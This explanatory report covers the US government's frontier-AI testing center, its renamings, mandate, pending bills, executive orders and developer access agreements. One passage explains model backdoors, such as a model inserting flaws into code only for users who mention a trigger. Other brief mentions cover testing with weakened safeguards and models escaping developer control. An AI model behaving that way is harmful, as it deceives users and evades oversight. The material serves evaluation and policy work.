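# The Commerce Department's Center for Testing Frontier AI Models, and the Funding Sam Altman Sought for It in 2026

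## What the Commerce Department's testing center is and what Altman asked for

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models, some before their public release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and technical standards, and has had three names since 2023. On June 3, 2026, when the office was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman came to Washington to ask Congress to spend more on this testing. He also asked lawmakers not to require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

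The Commerce Department was already testing models with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a statement that day, OpenAI called for the government to expand that work and add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). It opposed proposals, none of them yet law, that would require developers to get federal consent before a public launch. OpenAI had a financial interest in the outcome. It was preparing to file for a stock market listing, and Reuters noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed down new models or pushed companies to change how their products perform. That interest doesn't make Altman's argument wrong, but the argument needs support from someone other than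 OpenAI.

Semafor listed Senator Bernie Sanders, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries among the people Altman was due to meet. He was also scheduled to visit the White House, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). The meeting with Sanders was to cover a separate topic, the senator's plan for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of big AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. Johnson told CNBC afterwards that his meeting with Altman had been "very good, productive" and that they had discussed what a "light touch" regulatory framework should look like, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

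On the day of the visit, OpenAI published a policy paper, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" (hereafter the blueprint), that asked for evaluations to become mandatory later. Press accounts of the visit gave only part of OpenAI's position. The Next Web accurately summarized the pitch as one for "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them", but it also described the visit as an effort to keep government review voluntary. OpenAI's two requests are compatible, because a company can accept a legal duty to submit its models for testing and still oppose a government veto over their release.

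According to the web page that introduced it, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on state laws such as California's SB 53, a stronger CAISI as the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety, and a broader effort across government to prepare for national security and public safety risks. Claims Journal reported that the paper also calls for fuller disclosure of what government evaluations find and more oversight of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve themselves while developers are still building them. OpenAI could still press for this center in particular because the White House had not yet decided which agencies would carry out the voluntary reviews that President Trump had called for the day before.

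### One center, three names

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 at an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom. According to the EA Crux Project's entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with a budget of $10 million, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and it signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. It also took part in the US and British governments' first joint evaluation, which tested Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute had no direct regulatory authority even then, so its lack of a veto over releases predates both the Trump administration and Altman's request.

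Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's second name, CAISI, on June 3, 2025, a year before Altman's visit. The new name dropped the word "safety," as MeriTalk noted in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure. The institution itself continued, though its work may have changed. In slides from that month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary government contact for testing and joint research, and confirmed that it would stay inside NIST. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a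 new name.

The third name came from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign from an offhand complaint in July 2025 to a speech at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, in which Trump said that all US documents would switch to "Super Intelligence". On September 29 he signed an executive order that made the switch official policy for the executive branch. NIST's general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last edited the next day, September 30.

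The center's own change of name is harder to date, but it most likely happened in the eight weeks after the September order, which is the obvious cause. The center was still using the name CAISI when it published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. By November 24 NIST was using the new name in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment on a draft document.

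Little besides the center's name seems to have changed. NIST lists the center's functions on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, keeps a copy of the page from when the center was called CAISI. The items on working with other federal agencies and representing US interests abroad are worded the same in both versions, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". The legal meaning has not changed either. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order covers non-statutory documents and defines Super Intelligence as whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence.

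The new name can still mislead, because in the industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, while the center tests the commercial models that companies are building and selling now. Congress may not adopt the term. Giella quoted Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who guaranteed that from 2027 lawmakers would not call AI "SI" unless they meant a model at or near superintelligence. If Lieu is right, laws about the center and the center's own publications will use different terms for the same technology.

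### Testing, approval and two kinds of law about money

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models need testing because they are general-purpose. A single model may write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, so its developer cannot tell from its intended use what else it can do. Anthropic's Mythos was the model that most worried Washington in the spring of 2026. The company disclosed in April that it was good at finding security gaps in computer systems.

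Pre-deployment evaluation is this kind of testing done before a model's public release. The developer gives the testers access to the model, and they set it tasks related to a particular danger, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it. They then score how far it gets. Developers normally add safeguards against harmful use, such as refusal training and filters, but these can hide what the model is able to do. If a model refuses to answer a question about a toxin, the testers still do not know whether it could have answered. Companies therefore also give the center versions with weaker safeguards, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

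If testers find a serious problem before a model is released, the developer can fix it, add protection or warn the people whose systems are exposed while attackers still don't have the model. When the center signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. Axios called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

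A government agency can test a product without deciding whether it may be sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crashes cars into barriers and publishes star ratings, but a poor rating does not take a car off the market. A new drug, however, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before a company may sell it in the United States. An approval requirement for AI, also called licensing, would apply a similar rule to frontier models. When Altman visited, the center could examine a model and tell the developer what it had found, but the developer decided what to do next.

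Making the tests mandatory would not by itself change who makes that last decision, so OpenAI could ask for mandatory evaluations later and oppose approvals without contradicting itself. But the two are closer than the company's statement suggested, because once the law forbids releasing a model until the tests are finished, a slow or understaffed tester can delay the release without refusing it.

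Lutnick had made much the same distinction a year earlier. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes remarks he made at an awards ceremony in May 2025, when he said people want somewhere to go to ask "Has someone checked out this model?" and added, "we're not going to regulate it." On this point Altman was asking Congress to leave existing policy alone, and only his request for money needed Congress to act.

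Congress funds programs in two steps, which news reports often confuse. An authorization is a law that sets up a body or program and may cap its funding, but it provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that covers a fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year it ends. A center can therefore have a generous authorization and still lack money, and an agency can use funds Congress gave it for broader purposes to pay for a center that no statute mentions.

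The House Science Committee's (2026) bill text, dated June 22, 2026, less than three weeks after Altman's visit, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of enactment. Such a law would give the center a firmer basis than a secretary's announcement does and protect its name from another rebranding. It would not fund the center's scientists, however, so Altman's request for more testing money is ultimately a request to the members of Congress who write the appropriations.

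### Why the government tests models that companies already test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models for dangerous abilities and know those models better than any outsider. The best reason for a government laboratory to test them too is that it can use classified information; merely repeating the companies' work would be hard to justify. A company can ask its model how to make a pathogen spread more easily, but judging whether the answer would help an attacker requires knowing what works in practice, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Under the agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the center was to test models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

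The center's stated role is to lead unclassified evaluations, and it coordinates with the other agencies that hold most of these secrets. It does this partly through a taskforce named Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which NIST described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce started with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 it included people from more than ten agencies. This arrangement probably explains why OpenAI asked for scientists in biological weapons and national security. The center needs people who can talk to weapons experts elsewhere in government and turn those experts' knowledge into tests, and these people need security clearances before they can start.

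A more familiar argument is that the tester should be independent of the seller. A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides when it has done enough, and earns money once the model is out. Even a team acting in good faith may stop looking too early if it is under pressure to ship. Chris Fall, the center's director at the time of the May agreements, told Nextgov and other outlets in a statement that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". The center's own independence is limited, though, because it sees unreleased models by agreement with the companies, and a developer that disliked its treatment could stop agreeing. The center is also supposed to be industry's main contact in the government, a role that fits awkwardly with examining companies' models.

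The center can also compare models from different companies. Each company picks its own tasks, settings and scoring, so two published results on biological risk, for example, may not measure the same thing. Companies can't examine each other's unreleased models, but the center can examine some of them. The Decoder reported that by May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It can therefore set the same tasks for each developer's models and notice when an ability that first appeared at one company turns up at the others. It can do this for foreign models too, but only after their release. NIST's news listing shows that in April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

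## The center's mandate and its basis in law

The center's mandate is a list of six functions on a NIST web page. The list comes from Lutnick's June 2025 statement announcing the name CAISI and has barely changed since. Congress has never enacted a list of its own, although members of both chambers proposed one in 2026. The six functions cover much more than the testing that Altman wanted Congress to fund.

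### The six functions

The center works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and it helps industry write voluntary standards. Private bodies, whose members are largely companies, write most technical standards in the United States, and NIST contributes measurements, draft text and staff time. A buyer can write a voluntary standard into a contract and a legislature can write it into law, so advice may bind companies years later. This work includes the draft on "uplift" that NIST released for comment in November 2026. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what that person could do without it, and two laboratories that measure it differently can reach different conclusions about the same model.

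Pre-deployment evaluation falls under another function, in which the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security. It is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favors abilities that testers can score over more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, though the list is open-ended and does not exclude them. The agreements of May 2026 also provide for testing in classified environments, so "unclassified" is already too narrow a description.

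The center also assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, how widely people use foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Its page does not define "adversary", but a June 2026 House bill uses a definition from defense law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The center can do much of this work without a developer's permission, because anyone can download models like Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it assessed in 2026. Some of the work, such as finding out how many businesses have adopted a Chinese model, is closer to market research than to laboratory measurement.

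The center also looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model could insert flaws into code only for users who mention a certain company. Testers who don't know the trigger may never find it, so a clean result cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. Political influence is easier to detect, because testers can ask several models the same sensitive questions and compare the answers. This function covers only adversaries' systems, so the center would have to find any backdoor in an American model through its general security work.

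The center develops its methods and carries out its assessments in coordination with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the intelligence agencies. This gives it no authority over them. The center can ask an Energy Department laboratory to help design a test of a model's chemical knowledge, but the laboratory's managers decide whether its chemists have the time.

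The center's last function is to represent the United States abroad, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping secure US dominance of international standards. This advocacy is in tension with the center's measurement work, because a European regulator who reads its findings on an American model knows that the same office is also supposed to argue against European rules for that model.

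### What changed in 2025

The voluntary testing predates Lutnick's list. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing and directed the Commerce Department to build a lasting capacity for unclassified tests before release. The memorandum named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a model's ability to act without human direction, and left nuclear risks to the Energy Department. Lutnick's statement kept the first three risks and the role of main contact but omitted autonomy.

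The six functions also leave out two earlier tasks. Under Biden's memorandum, testers were to examine, where appropriate, risks to civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy and discrimination. The institute's founding announcement in November 2023 had also included work on authenticating AI-generated content, so that people could tell whether a picture or recording came from a machine. The subject of the guidelines also changed from safety to security. Security is mainly about attackers and misuse, while safety also covers harm that a system causes without any attack or misuse.

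Most of Lutnick's additions dealt with assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of those systems and their possible backdoors. The institute already had an international role. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network of similar institutes from other countries, which wanted to agree on testing methods. Lutnick's 2025 statement changed that role from cooperation to defending American companies against foreign regulation.

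The center "survived the transition" between administrations, as MeriTalk put it, and changed less than Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation implied. Its core task was still to test models by agreement with their developers, but its instructions changed on the range of harms to look for and how much attention to give China.

The White House enlarged the mandate seven weeks later with its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan put the center in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It called for the center to look for vulnerabilities and backdoors in adversaries' AI systems used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. It also called for research on whether Chinese models reflect Communist Party talking points and censorship, with the results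 published where appropriate.

The plan also called for the center to help NIST publish guidance that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare testing methods. It gave the center supporting roles in biosecurity evaluations, a hackathon for academics to probe AI systems, standards for teams that respond to AI incidents, and a new center at Homeland Security for sharing information about AI threats.

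One item in the plan brought back part of the focus on AI safety that the center's change of name had seemed to discard. The center was to join the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation in a program on interpretability, control and robustness, all central subjects of AI safety. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. Control research looks for ways to prevent harm even from a model that does not behave as its developers intended. However, the plan's items were all recommended actions, and it came with no money, so the center had more work to do without new resources for it.

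### What the center cannot do

The center cannot make a developer hand over a model. If a company declines, the center can wait for the release and buy access like any other customer, but it has to work around the safeguards the company built for the public.

The center also has no subpoena power to demand documents. A developer's internal test results, training records and incident logs could help it decide where to look, but it sees only what the company chooses to share. It cannot fine anyone for ignoring its guidelines, and it cannot stop a release, even if a test shows that the model gives real help with a chemical weapon.

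These limits exist because, under American law, an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Congress has given NIST the job of measurement, research and help with standards. The Commerce Department has coercive powers elsewhere. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, can require a license to export advanced chips. Those powers belong to that bureau under export control law, and the center cannot use them to gain access to a model.

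A president can find some power to compel AI developers in older laws, so NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) slightly overstated the case when it concluded that any regulations would have to come from Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the largest models, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

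Trump's own order of June 2, 2026, by contrast, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The White House still held that position on September 29, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). For now, any new power for the center would therefore have to come from a bill that Congress passes and the president accepts.

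### A center without a statute of its own

FedScoop noted in its coverage of the bills that Congress has not formally authorized the center. This does not make the center's work unlawful, because NIST's founding statute, as amended by Congress, covers work on AI standards, and a Commerce secretary can organize NIST employees into a named group to do that work. But the center exists as a separate group only because a secretary decided it should, and a later secretary can reverse that decision.

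Lutnick could rename the institute and rewrite its functions without needing approval from Congress. A successor could just as easily merge the center into another part of NIST, drop the national security evaluations or close it. Congress could object and attach conditions to NIST's funding, but only after the change had been made. A developer deciding whether to schedule its releases around the center's tests has reason to wonder whether the center will still run them in three years.

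The president can also give work suited to the center to other agencies, because no statute prevents it. The June 2026 executive order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions the center. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to models. These agencies must consult several officials, including the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to fall under the framework. The White House gave other agencies the lead in cyber evaluation less than a year after its Action Plan had put the center in charge of national security evaluations.

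Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, including records of a company's dealings with the center. The act already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but a company may worry that a court will decide a particular test record does not qualify. Congress can remove most of that doubt by exempting the records by statute, as all three 2026 proposals would do.

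The present arrangement has some advantages. AI changes quickly, and a secretary can rewrite the center's list of functions in an afternoon, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law. Congress has also funded the center without authorizing it, providing up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. And a statute would not stop a secretary from leaving the center's posts empty. But a secretary can now close the center without persuading Congress or defying it, which would be necessary if the law required the center to exist.

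### Three proposals in Congress

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, got further than any other bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In the Senate, Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, in February. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

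| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the center | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum in the section on the center |
| Expiry of the center's section | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None |
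| Progress in 2026 | Introduced June 18; approved by House Science Committee June 25 | Released in June; parts introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23 | Introduced February 26; referred to Senate Commerce Committee |

**H.R. 9363** is closest to the center's current work. In a version dated two days before the bill's introduction, the director would evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, look for security flaws and foreign interference, and support voluntary standards. The director would also make voluntary agreements with developers for classified and unclassified evaluations. The bill would add radiological and nuclear threats to the current list of three risks. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish its own definition of a frontier system, based on what a system can do. The bill would also give the director a place in any White House process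 on AI policy, which the June order did not.

The bill withholds "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" from the center. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This should make companies more candid, but it also means a state regulator could not act on a company's disclosure of a dangerous flaw to the center. The regulator could presumably act if it learned of the flaw some other way.

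The sum was the main open question in committee. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially hired technical experts. Chairman Brian Babin of Texas also favored a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, and promised to "get that number right" later. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Both parties evidently want the center to exist, but the vote is weak evidence that they will fund it, because members put off the decision about money.

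The bill's dates also don't quite match. It authorizes money for the center through fiscal 2032, but if Congress had enacted it in late 2026, the center's section would have expired in late 2031, only weeks or months into that fiscal year. The center could then continue by a secretary's decision, as it does now, but it would lose the legal protection the bill was meant to provide.

**The Great American AI Act draft** would change the center's character by giving it regulatory power over private auditors, though not over the companies that build the models. The center would license these auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, set their rules on conflicts of interest, receive their reports on developers and refer problems to the Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke their licenses. The draft gives the center's director 27 duties. Some match the center's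 present functions, and many others repeat S. 3952 almost word for word, including duties to study how the government might use AI against fraud and to keep a list of occupations that need training.

The draft would require a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Catastrophic risks are defined as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the center within 15 days. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, but the Attorney General or participating state attorneys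 general would have to sue to collect them. Auditors "must be granted sufficient access to company materials", according to the sponsors' summary, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The center would read the auditors' reports, but its own evaluations of models would still depend on developers' cooperation.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year, more than H.R. 9363 would, but that money would also have to cover licensing auditors and handling incident reports. The draft lets the center charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation. It also contains the same ban on using companies' information to regulate them. That ban is hard to reconcile with a duty to refer audit findings for enforcement, and the sponsors would need to say which provision prevails.

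The draft would also override many state laws on AI, so a lawmaker who supports the center may still vote against the draft. Its sponsors soon began to split it up. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), it covers transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, and would replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. With H.R. 9363 already through committee, Congress could give the center a basis in statute without first settling the harder argument over what developers must do.

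**S. 3952** gives the center the mildest mandate. The center's mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, using information that is public or that companies volunteer. The bill restores the work on labeling and authenticating AI-generated content that Lutnick's list had dropped. It also includes the Action Plan's twice-yearly meetings and its help for agencies that want to run their own evaluations. The listed functions do not include comparing American models with Chinese ones. A separate section has the Commerce and Energy departments run a voluntary program for testing general-purpose models, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary.

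Like the House bill, S. 3952 gives the director no new enforcement authority. Its secrecy rule may be too strict for the center's own purposes. A company decides which of its information is confidential, and only that company and the center may then see it, though other agencies could receive combined data with identifying details removed. The center relies on weapons experts elsewhere in government, and under this rule it would have trouble showing them the results it most needs them to interpret.

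None of these texts would make evaluation before release mandatory, as OpenAI wants. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint, calls that requirement the blueprint's centerpiece. In all three proposals, the section that establishes the center leaves access to unreleased models voluntary. H.R. 9363 comes closest to Altman's narrower request for more federal testing.

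The American Institute of Physics's legislative record, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the June 25 committee vote as the bill's last action. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee.

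## How companies give the center access to unreleased models

The center can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. By May 2026, five companies had agreed, each in a separate arrangement with the center. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created another way for developers to give the government early access, but it put other agencies in charge. In September, six companies signed a safety pact with Trump. The pact covers controls and audits inside the companies, and its reported terms don't include government access to models.

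### What passes between developer and tester

The center and a company first sign general terms, and the company later gives access to particular models. Testers send prompts through an ordinary interface to a model running on the company's computers and read its answers, as paying customers do. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Access through the interface is enough for many tests. For others, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on May 5, 2026. NIST gave no figures.

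Testing in a classified environment probably requires more from the company. Agencies normally keep computers that hold classified information off the public internet, so testers could not use it to reach the company's servers. Someone would have to install a copy of the model, including its weights, on an approved system outside the company's usual storage. NIST has announced that the newer agreements support classified testing but has not described the setup.

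A developer's documents would also help the testers, who could start where the company's own staff got worrying results. NIST's announcement mentions "information-sharing" but doesn't list anything a company must provide. Evaluators from across the government may take part, according to the announcement, so a company that signs with a small office in the Commerce Department may be showing its model to several agencies.

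In return, the developer gets feedback, such as a prompt that defeats one of its filters. NIST calls the changes companies then make "voluntary product improvements".

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's August 29 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Access after release is useful because companies keep adjusting a model's safeguards, so the public version may differ from the one tested earlier. The institute and the companies also agreed to research together how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give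 the companies feedback, working closely with its counterpart in the British government.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), the memoranda were not legally binding, so the institute could not have enforced them if either company had launched a model without showing it to the institute first. The announcement also did not define "major" in the phrase "major new models". Companies often release an improved model as an update to an old one, and they could have argued that such an update did not count.

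The center later renegotiated both agreements. MeriTalk reported that the new versions reflect the Trump administration's priorities, which NIST said come from the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST has not published when or how the agreements changed. The plan came out in July 2025, so the center probably finished the renegotiation between then and May 2026. The 2024 announcement had tied the testing to "safety risks" in general and to Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. The revised agreements presumably follow the center's newer list of functions, which emphasizes demonstrable risks to national security.

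On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements cover evaluating models before release, assessing them afterwards and "targeted research". NIST said the center drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Unlike the 2024 announcement, this one does not mention the British institute.

NIST described all five agreements in short press releases, which leave out most of what a lawyer would look for:

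- how many days before a launch the company must give access, and how long the testers keep it
- whether the company must wait for the results before it releases the model
- what the testers may tell other agencies, Congress or the public
- how they must store the model and the test records
- how either side can end the agreement

Timing matters most because a team that gets a model three days before launch can run prepared questions but has little time to study a surprising answer or build a new test around it. With six weeks, it could do both. Because the deadlines are secret, nobody outside the center and the companies can tell whether a developer has met them.

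### The June 2026 executive order

Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the order in May. The Associated Press (2026) reported that he canceled an Oval Office event with technology executives because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Review was voluntary in both versions. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the signed order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and quoted Politico's description of the change as the industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight.

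Under the text in the Federal Register, the agencies first develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks, and set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

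News reports often simplified the order's 30-day period. NPR described it as coming before public release, but in the order it comes before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. Government access could therefore begin well over a month before a public launch. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the order instructs AI companies that they have "up to 30 days" to submit their models. That sounds like a compulsory deadline, although the same article calls the process voluntary. Thirty days is the longest the government's early access should last, and the order sets no minimum and no penalty for a company that gives no access.

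The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the design work, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The Treasury also leads in forming a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The cybersecurity agency helps get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to other agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks.

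The center has no assigned role, but the agencies consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, who could bring in the center's staff. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep doing its work alongside the NSA (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). OpenAI wanted the center to run the evaluations, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported, even though Altman had said the order "gets the balance right".

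The order also covers less than the center's agreements do. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking. The center could still test such a model for biological risks under its agreements, so the order cannot replace them, even if the NSA turns out to be better at judging a model's hacking ability.

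### A framework that only participants can read

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials briefed companies on August 4. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that take part. The order requires the cyber benchmarking to be classified but does not require the framework to be secret. A White House official told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

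Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible, to be held in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies will review the models together.

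Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some use of their model while the government examined it, which would be a large concession by the companies. The phrase could also refer to government employees. That reading would fit the order better, because the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access. The framework's text would show which reading is correct.

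Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are apparently outside the framework. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Semafor pointed out before the briefing that a smaller company without an invitation might have to decide whether to join the process without having seen its terms. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would make it a smaller change for OpenAI or Anthropic than for a newcomer.

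On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signers ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that parts might need to stay secret but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of its reviews. They also warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. This second argument is harder for the White House to answer on security grounds, because publishing the definition of a covered company or the length of a review would reveal little to a foreign spy about how the NSA tests a model.

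### The pact of September 2026

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia and with Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

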